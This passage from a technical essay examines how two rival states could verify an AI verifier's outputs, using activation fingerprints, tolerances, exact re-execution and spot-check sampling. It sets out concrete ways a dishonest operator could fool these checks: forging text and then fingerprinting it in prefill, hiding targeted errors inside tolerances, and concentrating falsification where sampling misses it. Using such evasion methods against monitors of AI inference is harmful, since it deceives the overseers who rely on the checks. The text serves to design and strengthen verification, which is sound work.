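- how large the mean difference between mantissas may be, among the numbers whose exponents match
- how large the median difference between those mantissas may be

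The checker rejects the fingerprint if any threshold is exceeded. For 12.5 and 12.5625, the exponents match and the mantissas are 72 and 73, which is a harmless difference. 15.9375 and 16 are also neighbours in BF16, but their exponents differ because 16 is a power of two. An honest operator will therefore cause some exponent mismatches, so the first threshold can't be zero. A few large errors raise the mean, and a small shift in most of the numbers raises the median.

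### Why large numbers are steadier

The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of its terms, so a tiny total can have as much error as a large one when large positive and negative terms cancel. If rounding can move every number in an activation by up to 0.05, the effect on each stored BF16 number depends on how large that number is.

| Number | Range after rounding error | BF16 step at this size | Effect |
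|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.95 to 40.05 | 0.25 | none, still stored as 40 |
| 3 | 2.95 to 3.05 | 0.016 | mantissa moves by up to 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.002 | mantissa moves by up to 26 |
| 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.0001 | exponent and even sign can change |

TOPLOC picks the 128 largest numbers. A random selection would include many small ones, whose exponents would differ between honest runs. The main remaining risk is that the 128th and 129th largest swap places between runs. The checker then evaluates the polynomial at a position the operator never used and gets an arbitrary value, which usually counts as one exponent mismatch.

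Ong and colleagues tested honest runs in which the operator and the checker used different types of GPU, divided the matrices among different numbers of GPUs, or ran different attention kernels. All of these runs passed the check. With the same thresholds, the check detected every run with a changed model, prompt or number format.

### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues use all the numbers in an activation instead of the largest. Their method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activation by a random matrix that mixes its thousands of numbers into a few. The operator and the checker generate the same matrix P from a shared seed. It has k rows, each with D entries, where D is the length of the activation and k is much smaller. The rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. If a is the operator's activation and â the checker's, then

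f = Pa, f̂ = Pâ, d = ‖f − f̂‖

The operator sends f, and the checker treats a large distance d as a sign of a fault.

For example, suppose each activation has four numbers and the matrix has rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The operator's activation (10, 2, −4, 6) becomes the fingerprint (7, −1). An honest checker gets (10.1, 2, −4, 6) and the fingerprint (7.05, −0.95), so the distance d between the fingerprints is 0.07. If the operator had run a damaged model and got (12, 1, −4, 6), its fingerprint would be (7.5, 0.5) and d would be 1.52. In both cases d is about 0.7 times the distance between the full activations.

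The justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors. The number of rows needed depends on how many vectors are being compared and how accurate the distances must be, not on the length of the vectors. With 32 rows and activations of 4,096 numbers, distances shrink by a factor of about 11, and most are within about an eighth of the value that factor predicts. With two rows the estimate is very rough, so the checker has to average over several tokens.

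A projection can miss an error. In the example, adding (1, −1, −1, 1) to the activation leaves both numbers of the fingerprint unchanged. If the matrix is random, an accidental fault is unlikely to have this effect. The operator knows the matrix and could look for errors that leave the fingerprint unchanged, but it would need the correct activation to do so, and could then simply send the correct fingerprint.

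The table gives the restricted AUC for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tokens in the batch | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The token test needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000 for four-bit weights and 10,000 for the cache. With activations, the second state was enough to detect either fault within the first sentence or two of one page. For a wrong seed or temperature, the activation test scored about 0.51 at every batch size, no better than guessing, because these settings affect only the choice of tokens, not the forward pass.

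### Bytes per token and the disputed threshold

Karvonen and colleagues also compared how much data each method needs. They varied how many numbers each fingerprint contains and what share of tokens have a fingerprint, and looked for the smallest record that detects an eight-bit cache within 32 tokens at a restricted AUC of at least 0.999.

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
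|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 on both sides | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 on both sides | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 for the operator and H200 for the checker | 7.25 | 32 |

On the mixture-of-experts model, Activation-DiFR needs about 26 times as much data when the GPUs differ, because differences between honest runs then hide more of the fault. Even so, 7.25 bytes per token is about four kilobytes for a 600-token page, which would hardly matter to two states but matters more to a commercial service that handles millions of requests.

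Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detects a changed number format perfectly, and Karvonen and colleagues write that its thresholds fail to detect small deviations such as quantization, but these claims concern different changes. Replacing FP32 with BF16 throughout removes 16 of the 24 significant bits from every number, which a limit on mantissa differences can easily detect. Quantizing the weights to four bits or the cache to eight leaves the activations in BF16 and shifts them by an amount that can overlap with the noise between honest runs.

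Karvonen and colleagues object to TOPLOC's single set of thresholds for all models, which has to be loose enough for the noisiest one. The fingerprint itself was still effective in their experiments, where a classifier trained on TOPLOC's numbers for each model also came close to perfect detection of four-bit weights within a few tokens. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the objection. It reports that TOPLOC detected only 62 per cent of runs with four-bit integer weights, although the paper was promoting a rival method. Two states would do better to calibrate the thresholds for the one model they agree on.

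### Other things to fingerprint

Sun and colleagues give the operator a small neural network that condenses the last-layer activations for the prompt into a summary of about four kilobytes. The checker feeds the summary to another small network, which predicts which words the prompt contained. The two networks are trained together on the agreed model's activations, so the prediction should fail for any other model. The checker never runs the language model, and a check takes less than 0.01 seconds. Without further protection, an operator could skip the language model and compute a passing summary directly, and this attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. A trusted platform therefore also gives users a secret that is used in the calculation. Across five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, the method wrongly rejected 3.49 per cent of honest answers on average and accepted fewer than 3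 per cent of answers from smaller models. The summary covers only the prompt, so an operator could process the prompt with the agreed model and write the answer with another.

**Probabilities of likely tokens.** *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method that the company Inference.net developed for its network of privately owned GPUs. The operator reports the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at every position, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression. The checker recomputes them at ten random positions, pools the values, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The result is close to 1 when the two sets of values are alike, and the checker accepts 0.95 or higher. With a three-billion-weight Llama model, honest runs on an H100 and an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999. An eight-bit floating-point version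 scored about 0.15, and a model with one billion weights about 0.006. The company ran these tests itself, using 40 positions and ten tokens at each, so the detection results come from different settings than the size and speed figures.

An operator can disturb the early layers in ways that barely affect the largest numbers in the last layer. Baser and colleagues therefore have the operator commit to the activations after every block, using a cryptographic method based on polynomials in several variables. Once the operator has published the commitment, the checker picks some layers, has the operator reveal a few entries with proof that they belong to the commitment, and recomputes those entries from the weights. The commitment no longer matches if any number changes, so the checker allows a tolerance for rounding only when comparing the recomputed entries with the revealed ones.

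For a Llama model with 13 billion weights, this added about 1 per cent to the operator's running time and took the checker 12 milliseconds without a GPU. It detected 96 per cent of attacks, compared with 83 per cent for TOPLOC. Baser and colleagues designed some of the attacks to defeat last-layer fingerprints, so the comparison needs care. They also list a detection rate of zero for raw last-layer activations in their table, but describe them in the text as a high-accuracy upper bound.

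They state that the method doesn't prove the whole inference was correct. It can miss a fault in a layer the checker didn't pick, and the guarantee fails if whoever generated the system's public parameters kept the secret numbers used to make them. The checker sees only a few activations, which would appeal to two states with secrets to keep, but the protocol assumes the checker already has the input, which here would be the laboratory records.

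### Use in a training run

TOPLOC has worked in at least one large system. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts. Volunteers around the world generated the attempts on their own GPUs, including consumer ones, and anyone could join. The company had no reason to trust them, since a volunteer could earn the same reward for less work by running a smaller model.

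Each volunteer's machine ran vLLM in BF16 and attached a TOPLOC fingerprint to every text. Trusted machines replayed the texts in prefill and compared fingerprints before any text entered the training data. The volunteers' software computed fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU continued with the next tokens, which reduced throughput by only about 1 per cent. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, and checkers can reduce the work further by testing a random sample, because volunteers don't know which texts will be checked.

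### Text that the model did not choose

A matching fingerprint shows that the agreed model produces these activations when it reads this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Suppose the agreed model, given the first state's records, would have written a page ending in YES. The first state writes its own page ending in NO, runs the records and the page through the agreed model in one prefill pass, and saves the fingerprints. The second state replays the page and gets the same activations apart from rounding, because both states ran the agreed model on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" instead of "generation authenticity". The limitation applies to every method in this section that summarises activations or probabilities.

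Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the main commercial motive for cheating, because the operator has to run the full model to produce them. Cheating can still save money, though, because prefill is faster than decode. If prefill costs a quarter as much as decode and a small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, an operator can generate the text with the small model, compute fingerprints with the large one, and pay 35 per cent of what honest inference would cost. A state that wants a particular verdict would have a motive to cheat even if it saved no money.

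Singh makes a related complaint that TOPLOC checks only the prompt and misses an operator who switches models for the answer. That is wrong for the version used in the training run, which fingerprinted the generated tokens. An operator who sent the small model's own activations would fail the check, but one who ran the small model's answer through the large model and sent the resulting activations would pass. The same method defeats LOGIC, because an operator can use it to get the large model's log-probabilities for any text.

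Jaghouar and colleagues added checks on the text itself. One examines the probabilities that the large model gives to the reported tokens. In text from the large model, these cluster near 1, while text from a smaller model adds a second cluster near 0, made up of tokens the large model would rarely choose. A text must also either reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1, so that volunteers can't save work by stopping early. These checks are suited to catching a volunteer who swaps the model for thousands of texts. They would not catch a government that changed one word, since a single improbable token doesn't form a cluster.

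A shared seed also lets the verifier check how the words were chosen. For applications that need the highest confidence, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR, which checks the forward pass, with their token test, which checks that each word follows from the logits and the noise generated from the seed. In the forged page, the final NO would lose to YES by a margin that the second state can compute, and many of the words leading up to it would also lose to other words.

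Against a determined operator, the combination is only as sensitive as the token test. The first state could generate its page with an eight-bit cache, then run the finished page through the agreed model in BF16 and send those fingerprints. These would match, so the second state would have to detect the fault from the tokens alone, which took about 10,000 tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fingerprints detect such a fault in 16 tokens only if the operator computes them during generation, as a company with a misconfigured server would.

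## What a tolerance lets a dishonest operator change

A checker who accepts differences within a tolerance relies on a short argument:

1. Rounding makes honest runs differ by small amounts.
2. A report that passes the check differs from the correct result by no more than that.
3. Accepted reports are therefore harmless.

The argument is good enough for accidental errors, but a dishonest operator can choose its errors, so each step needs a closer look.

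Differences between honest runs are small when both parties compute in FP32. They are much larger in 16-bit formats, and they grow with every GPU type and program that the parties agree to count as honest. Whether they are small enough for a tolerance to catch cheating depends on the smallest change that would benefit a dishonest operator, and measurements of honest runs can't show what that change is.

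An accepted report is sure to be close to the correct result only if the checker compares complete results from two separate runs. An average over tokens can hide one bad word, because a single token with a margin of 1.3 adds only about 0.002 to the average of a 600-token page. Yao and colleagues set limits on single operations, but when a dispute narrows to one operation, both parties compute it from the operator's inputs, so the comparison misses anything the operator changed earlier. Every operation can be within its limit while the final result is far from correct.

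A dishonest operator can change a model's answer with errors no larger than those rounding might produce. Suppose the gap between the YES and NO logits is the sum of an activation's 4,096 numbers, each off by 0.001. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the gap typically moves by about 0.064. If the operator makes them all negative, the gap falls by 4.1, which would reverse a YES that led by 2.5 logits. The Euclidean distance between the reported activation and the correct one is 0.064 in both cases, so a checker who measures only that distance can't distinguish the operator's errors from random ones.

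### How much room the limits leave

Yao and colleagues measured what a dishonest operator could achieve under their limits for single operations. The operator knew the model, the input and every limit, and tried to make the model choose a particular different answer. It could alter any result inside the model by up to the limit for that operation. For each model, the researchers made 1,250 attempts against the limits measured on real GPUs and 2,500 against the limits from rounding theory.

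The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The ranges cover five groups of target answers, from those closest to the model's own choice to those furthest away.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, including limits three times as wide | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, assuming that errors partly cancel | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Theoretical worst case | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

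The worst-case limit leaves a dishonest operator the most room to alter results, so the procedure allows a dispute to go to a committee that applies the measured limits.

The zeros in the first row are less reassuring for an AI verifier than they look. For each input, the experimenters ranked the possible answers by how many logits they were behind the model's choice, divided them into five groups and drew one target at random from each. Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary make no sense in a given sentence. The reported averages imply that even the closest group in Qwen3-8B was about 18 logits behind, which makes the target roughly 66 million times less probable than the model's choice. The test therefore mostly measured whether an operator could make the model write something absurd. YES and NO are both sensible answers to a question about a laboratory, and the gap between them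 may be only a few logits.

The failed attempts are more informative about such cases. In the closest group, they narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77 logits under the measured limits and 2.05 logits under limits three times as wide. If YES and NO are the only candidates, a lead of 0.77 logits gives the leading answer a probability of 68 per cent, and a lead of 2.05 logits gives it 89 per cent. An operator might therefore be able to reverse a verdict that the model held with moderate confidence. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not include two-way verdicts, for which the shift might be larger or smaller.

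FP32 rounding alone would hardly ever move the final logits that far, so a checker that compared them with those from its own complete run would notice the difference. But the search for a faulty operation might then find none outside its limit, and the operator would pass the check despite the wrong output. The parties could prevent this by also setting a limit on the final logits, which would apply even if nobody could tell where the difference arose.

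### Sixteen bits or thirty-two

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, compared honest noise directly with the smallest changes that alter a model's answer. Their system, AFTune, lets customers audit the fine-tuning and inference that a cloud company performs for them. The company saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers and gives the customer their hashes. The customer later picks a block, and a trusted execution environment at the company repeats it from the saved input. If y is the saved output and ŷ the repeated one, the block passes when

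‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. The hashes stop the company from altering the saved numbers afterwards. The comparison still needs a tolerance, because the company computes on a GPU and the trusted environment on a CPU.

The experiments used two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models. In BF16, many of the changes that altered an answer were no larger, or only slightly larger, than the honest error. No threshold could have caught them without also rejecting many honest runs. In FP32, the honest error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller, far below the smallest harmful change in every configuration. Jin and colleagues conclude that FP32 should be the minimum for checking inference.

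The overlap in BF16 may be partly due to the equipment. A checker using the same type of GPU as the operator would probably measure less noise from honest runs than one using a CPU, and could set a narrower tolerance. Longer blocks increased this noise, since rounding errors build up over more layers before the comparison.

Changes to the weights were much harder to hide. Even in BF16, the smallest changes that planted a hidden behaviour or forced a wrong answer were orders of magnitude larger than the honest error. Each search had to change the model's answer to only one example, and a useful attack would usually have to affect more inputs and so need larger changes. Two published methods of planting hidden behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B also left large deviations in the blocks they altered. But a failed search doesn't prove that no smaller change exists, and the same caution applies to the zeros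 Yao and colleagues reported.

Commercial services normally run in 16-bit formats, where a tolerance is weakest. Jin and colleagues note that a dishonest company would rarely have time to work out a harmful change while a customer waited for an answer, which they call "a practical mitigation rather than a security guarantee". Time pressure offers even less protection between the two states, since a page of findings about laboratory records could take days without arousing suspicion. Yao and colleagues assume that targeted cheating is unprofitable because it costs far more than the fee for the task. But the first state isn't working for a fee, and a false NO could be worth a great deal to it.

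The two states could agree to use FP32. In earlier measurements, it took several times as long to run as 16-bit formats, which would be a problem for a public service but manageable for a few questions a month. The operator would have to use FP32 for the original run as well.

### One word or a whole page

An agreement could require the AI verifier to output a single word or a page of findings that ends in one word. With a single word, the operator has only one token to change, and the checker can measure how far the reported word scored below the alternative. If the gap is large, rounding can't explain the mismatch. If it is small, the checker learns almost nothing, because an honest run could have produced either word. The checker has no other tokens to examine for a pattern, and the token test by Karvonen and colleagues needs at least hundreds.

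A page provides more evidence, but it also gives a dishonest operator more places to change a word. If up to 2 per cent of tokens differ between honest runs, a page of 600 tokens has up to a dozen places where more than one word could pass as honest. A different word in the second sentence can lead to a different conclusion, as in some of the maths problems that Du and colleagues ran in two number formats. By the end of the page, NO may lead YES by ten logits, and a replay of the final word from the text before it would show nothing unusual.

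A one-word verdict is therefore easier to change when the model's scores for YES and NO are nearly equal. When one score is clearly higher, a long text is easier to change, provided that its conclusion depends on an early near tie. The two states could treat a one-word verdict as inconclusive if its lead is smaller than the shift the tolerance could hide. To guard against a change at an early near tie in a long text, the checker could generate several pages of its own with different seeds. If those pages split between YES and NO, the records don't support a firm verdict, whether or not the operator cheated. These rules are untested, and the second requires several complete runs.

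### Exact or statistical checks

Cankaya argues that a checker should not accept approximate matches, because an operator who cheats only when detection is unlikely can use a published tolerance to see what will probably go unnoticed. He is concerned about unreported software changes and unreported requests in a batch, as well as altered outputs. A tolerance wide enough to allow a second type of GPU would usually also hide an extra request, because changing the GPU and adding a request alter the results by about the same amount. An operator could also hide information in any remaining freedom to choose tokens, and statistical checks limit the amount without eliminating it.

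Exact re-execution removes the freedom that a tolerance gives a dishonest operator, because a single wrong bit fails the check. Cankaya had to hold certain conditions fixed to get identical results, including the batch size at every forward pass, and asks the operator to record these conditions and the exact weights. With this record, and the sampling settings if the software draws tokens at random, the checker can repeat the computation on the same type of GPU or in an emulator. Any mismatch then means the record or the result is false.

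Karvonen and colleagues agree that an equality test is enough when the model, software and GPU are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant. But real services use custom kernels and several types of GPU, and customers may want to compare companies whose systems have little in common. An equality test would fail honest operators under those conditions, so Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary. They also think these checks leave an operator little freedom, because a shared seed allows almost no choice at most positions.

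The disagreement is mainly about how often a checker can obtain fixed conditions. The emulator that Cankaya published after the paper by Karvonen and colleagues shows that a checker doesn't always need the operator's hardware. But if the operator uses AMD chips or runs a mixture-of-experts model, the checker would still need matching equipment or a tolerance.

The choice between a statistical check and a demand for identical bits depends on what the operator could gain from a small deviation and whether the checker can dictate the operator's equipment. A company that serves a cheaper model saves money only if it does so for many requests, which gives a statistical check thousands of tokens to work with. Its customers can't choose its GPUs, so if they demanded identical bits, they would wrongly accuse most honest companies. Statistical checks suit that market, even though they would miss a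 single altered answer.

The first state could get everything it wants by altering one word. The two states can also write the GPU, the software and a batch size of one into their agreement, and they ask too few questions for speed to matter. They should require exact re-execution, and use an emulator if the second state can't buy the agreed GPU. If neither is possible, FP32 with a limit on the final logits would let the first state change less than a 16-bit tolerance would.

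Exact checks also have a weakness, because a harmless mistake fails them just as fraud does. If a clerk records a batch size of two instead of one, or a memory chip is faulty, most of the bits in an activation can differ. The size of the difference can help investigators find the cause. A difference typical of a wrong batch size would support the clerk's explanation, though a careful cheat could imitate it. The first state should therefore have to repeat the run under the correct record before the second accepts the explanation.

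## Spot-checking an AI verifier shared by rival parties

An agreement that covers hundreds of laboratories could require thousands of pages of findings a year. If the second state re-ran every job that produced them, it would need as much computing power as the first state used. In a spot check, it re-runs only a random sample. The first state doesn't know which jobs the second will pick, so it risks being caught whenever it falsifies one.

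### The procedure

A full procedure, assembled from several proposals, could have seven steps.

1. The states agree on the weights, software, GPU product, prompt and sampling settings. Each keeps a copy of everything, with its hash.
2. Before each job, the first state sends a hash of the input records. The two states then generate the job's seed together.
3. The first state runs the job and immediately sends a hash of the output and of a log of the running conditions, along with an activation fingerprint.
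4. Once a month, the states draw a random sample of that month's jobs.
5. For each job in the sample, the first state reveals the input, output and log, and the second checks them against the hashes.
6. The second state re-runs the job and compares the results, either bit for bit or within a tolerance.
7. If the results don't match, both states repeat the run. If they still disagree, they search for the first operation whose results differ.

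The hashes stop the first state from rewriting a record after the draw. A plain hash of a one-word output would reveal the word, because the second state could hash YES and NO and see which matches. The first state therefore adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals that number only if the draw picks the job.

Neither state should control the seed or the draw. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, randomise parts of network traffic with a coin-flip protocol that would also work here. Each state picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. When both hashes have arrived, the states reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as one state picked at random.

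The states have to draw the sample after the jobs have finished. Jin and colleagues point out that a cheat must then act without knowing which pieces of work, or how many, the checker will examine. If the states drew the sample while jobs were still running, the first state could adapt. Baker and colleagues suggest that it might, for instance, submit duplicates of a job until one was drawn.

The first state could also claim to have lost a record. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) reports 15 trials in which experimenters withheld a record's input, its output or the policy behind it from a system that checks chains of AI tasks by re-running them. The system marked every record as unavailable without re-running anything. The two states should count an unavailable record as a failed check, or losing records would become the easiest way to cheat. Storage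 costs would not justify missing records, since Baker and colleagues estimate them at about 0.01 per cent of the cost of inference.

### What the operator has to log

Cankaya lists five things the operator must record for a checker to reproduce every bit. The table also shows whether a checker with only a different type of GPU and no emulator would notice a false entry.

| Log entry | What it affects | Is a false entry noticeable on another type of GPU? |
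|---|---|---|
| GPU product | how the circuits add and approximate functions | probably not |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | every product | yes, for a different four-bit method |
| Division of the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode | the order in which GPUs combine partial sums | no |
| Software versions and kernels | the order of addition within an operation | yes for the attention implementation, no for the marlin kernel |
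| Batch size at every forward pass | which kernel the library picks | no |

The answer for the GPU product is an inference, and the others come from Cankaya's comparisons of A100s and H100s. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* explains why some false entries remain visible. A different algorithm does different mathematics, so its results differ by more than rounding would cause.

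A checker with the right GPU or an emulator would notice any false entry that changes even one bit of the output. A false entry that leaves the output unchanged, such as a batch size of five instead of four when both use the same kernel, would go unnoticed but wouldn't affect the verdict.

If the GPU product is missing from the record, the checker can try the few possibilities. Missing batch sizes are harder to recover, because a page of 600 tokens takes about 600 decode passes, each with its own batch size. With 64 possible sizes per pass, there are 64⁶⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test against a single hash of the last activation. If the operator had saved a hash for every pass, the checker could find the batch sizes one pass at a time, in at most 38,400 attempts. It is simpler for the parties to agree that a missing entry counts as a failed check.

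Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic, so the states also need to log the seed, the temperature and the prompt template. If they use batch-invariant kernels, they can leave the batch size out of the log, but they can no longer infer it from the output. They can avoid this trade-off by agreeing on ordinary kernels and a batch size of one.

### The size of the sample

Suppose a share p of the records is false. A record picked at random is then true with probability 1 − p. If the checker picks k records independently, all of them are true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

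P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya considers an operator who falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records and a checker who re-runs 3,200 of them. The probability that all 3,200 are true is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the checker finds at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time. A checker who re-ran 32,000 would almost always catch this operator, and would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching one who falsified only 0.01 per cent of records. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 samples work as well for a billion records as for a million.

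The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it, which is reasonable for bit-exact checks. *IMMACULATE* extends the formula to weaker checks. If a check exposes a false record only 1 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of records are false, each pick has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a false record. The checker then needs about 3,000 picks for a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

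A larger sample makes up for a weak check only if every false record has some chance of failing. An operator who knows the tolerance can keep every false record inside it. In tests reported in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, a dishonest operator re-ran the task five times, worked out the threshold that the checker would use, and submitted whichever of four prepared answers came closest to its own re-runs. The checker caught the operator in 3 of 15 trials, and in 2 of 15 when it re-ran the task more often. More re-runs give a more precise estimate of the distance between the answers but do not increase that distance. The checker compared texts by meaning, which is a crude test. One false answer swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles and still scored close to the correct one, because both covered the same topic.

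With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, checking a sample of 3,200 jobs would also produce about 32 false alarms, making a few real cheats hard to pick out. This gives the states another reason to prefer exact re-execution when they check many jobs.

### The cost of re-running

Cankaya estimates the cost with a common approximation, which counts two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight and token. He assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and requests of 6,000 tokens. The 3,200 samples are 50 batches of 64 requests, so re-running them takes

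2 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 64 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Spread over a day, this is 44 trillion operations a second. Cankaya calculates that three large server processors could do this at 60 per cent of their peak speed, or about 30 processors if emulating the GPU's rounding makes the work ten times slower. At the same model size, the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, would take about 100,000 times as many operations per day.

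In his upper estimate, with 500 batches and 100,000 tokens per request, the check needs 167 times as much computation. He puts this at about 275 processors, which assumes they run at peak speed. At 60 per cent of peak, it would take about 460, and emulation would raise the number to several thousand.

The slowdown from emulation is the least certain number. Cankaya says the factor is at least ten, while an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put it at around 10,000 for AI chips. The expert may have meant imitating a whole chip, whereas Cankaya's emulator reproduces only the rounding. A state that owns the agreed GPU avoids this slowdown. The approximation also leaves out the multiplications of queries, keys and values, which grow with the length of the text. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, these take as much computation as the feed-forward layers at about 12,000 tokens, and laboratory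 records could easily be longer than that.

### When false records come in groups

The 96 per cent figure is correct only if the 3,200 samples are independent, but they come from only 50 batches. A server normally runs one set of weights for a whole batch, so an operator who swaps the model would falsify all 64 requests in a batch. If 0.1 per cent of batches are false, the probability that the 50 sampled batches include a false one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

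The checker can make its samples independent again by picking one request from each of 3,200 different batches. On a GPU this takes 64 times as much computation, because the kernel depends on the batch size and the checker therefore has to fill the other 63 rows of each batch. An emulator could compute only the sampled row, adding numbers in the order the full batch would have used. This doesn't work for models in which other users' data affect the result.

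Running one request at a time removes this problem for the two states, but false records can still cluster in other ways. The first state might falsify every job about one laboratory, or every job in the week before an inspection. The second state could ensure that no group went unchecked by sampling separately for each laboratory and each week.

### One false verdict

Cankaya's formula is meant for an operator who misreports a percentage of a large workload, but the first state may need only one false verdict. Suppose it runs 10,000 jobs in a year and falsifies the one about its secret weapons laboratory. If the second state re-runs 3,200 jobs, the probability that the false one is among them is 32 per cent. To reach 96 per cent, it would have to re-run 9,600.

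In Jin and colleagues' version of the formula, the probability of detection is about 1 − (1 − π)ᵐ, where π is the share of records the checker examines and m is the number of false records. In their example, a company alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of work, and a customer who checks 1 per cent of the blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of detecting it. If only one record is false, the probability is π, so a larger workload doesn't improve the checker's chances.

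The states should therefore re-run every verdict that decides something, such as whether a laboratory has broken the agreement. Re-running only the last job is not enough if that job works from summaries the model wrote earlier. The first state could falsify a summary of one experiment, and the final job, run correctly on that summary, would return NO. The second state has to follow the hashes back from the verdict to every job whose output fed into it, and re-run those too. Random sampling is still useful for the other jobs because it can reveal a swapped model or a faulty server.

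### Secret inputs

Re-running a job requires its input, which here is the first state's laboratory records, and the first state will not give those to its rival. Even if it revealed the output and the log in step 5, the second state could not re-run the job.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a data centre that both sides believe is secure enough to re-run secret work without leaking it. The states could make the chips more secure, limit how much information can leave the building, and employ staff who live on site with little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to six years and might require new chips.

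Baker and colleagues split control of such a site between the two parties. The checker supplies, guards and operates the computers, which keeps the operator from tampering with the test. The operator controls the surrounding room, watches the staff, searches them for storage devices as they leave, and blocks radio signals. Only a yes or no needs to leave the room. A bribed guard could still carry secrets out, but the operator already runs that risk in its own data centres.

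The equipment is a harder problem. To get exact results, the site can emulate the first state's GPU on trusted computers or use a GPU of the same type. Emulation is slow, and no emulator yet covers every chip and model. But if the first state supplies the GPU, a hidden circuit could return whatever answer that state had claimed. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use by turning noise* proposes using both a computer that the checker trusts, which gives only approximate results, and an untrusted GPU of the same type as the first state's, which receives the input but not the operator's claimed output. A device on the network cable compares the GPU's result with the claim without showing the checker the secrets. A GPU that had stored false answers in advance for particular records might still pass this exact comparison, but checking against the trusted computer would expose any answer that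 differed by more than rounding. Both states would have to trust the comparing device.

The states could invent shared laboratory records, together or separately, and mix test jobs on them with the real jobs. The second state could re-run the test jobs freely. These jobs would expose a model retrained to overlook certain experiments, as long as the first state used that model for every job and the invented records mentioned those experiments. They would not expose a state that cheats on a single laboratory, because it knows which records describe its own weapons work and can run every other job honestly.

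Other methods provide assurance without showing the records to the second state. They include trusted execution environments, zero-knowledge proofs, and the sealed hardware described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which would issue a receipt for each job.

For decisive verdicts on secret records, re-execution at a mutually trusted site is the only one of these forms that tests the job in question. The states would have to build the site before they relied on the AI verifier, because neither would agree on its design during a dispute.

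### When honest runs give opposite verdicts

Under exact re-execution, two honest runs can produce different results only if a machine made an error or the log is wrong. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and about thirty memory errors per billion device-hours, so a second run will almost always resolve a mismatch caused by a machine error. If the mismatch remains, the states can correct the log or search for the operation that differs.

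If the check tolerates small numerical differences, both states can be honest and still get different verdicts. Suppose the operating state's output ends in NO and the checking state's in YES, and forced replay shows that the outputs diverged at a word where two candidates were almost tied. If the rules always let the same state's verdict stand, that state can choose the outcome of every close case.

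The states could instead fix a number of runs in advance and take the majority answer. If each run on these records has a 60 per cent chance of ending in NO, the majority answer from 21 runs will be NO about 83 per cent of the time, so the vote is more repeatable than a single run. It is not much better as evidence about the laboratory, because all 21 runs share whatever mistakes the model makes.

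It would be safer to record a split as no finding and to agree beforehand on what happens next. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity:

- asking the operator for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms control treaties
- a focused investigation of the laboratory or activity in question
- more intrusive checks, in which people inspect material that only programs could read before
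- a pause in the suspected work
- a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability

The last response is meant to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each ambiguous. Inspection is the better default after a split. If a split closed the case, the first state would gain from writing vague records that lead to splits. Defaulting to inspection gives the second state a reason to produce splits, but joint seeds and a fixed number of runs limit its ability to do so.

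### Re-execution in treaty proposals

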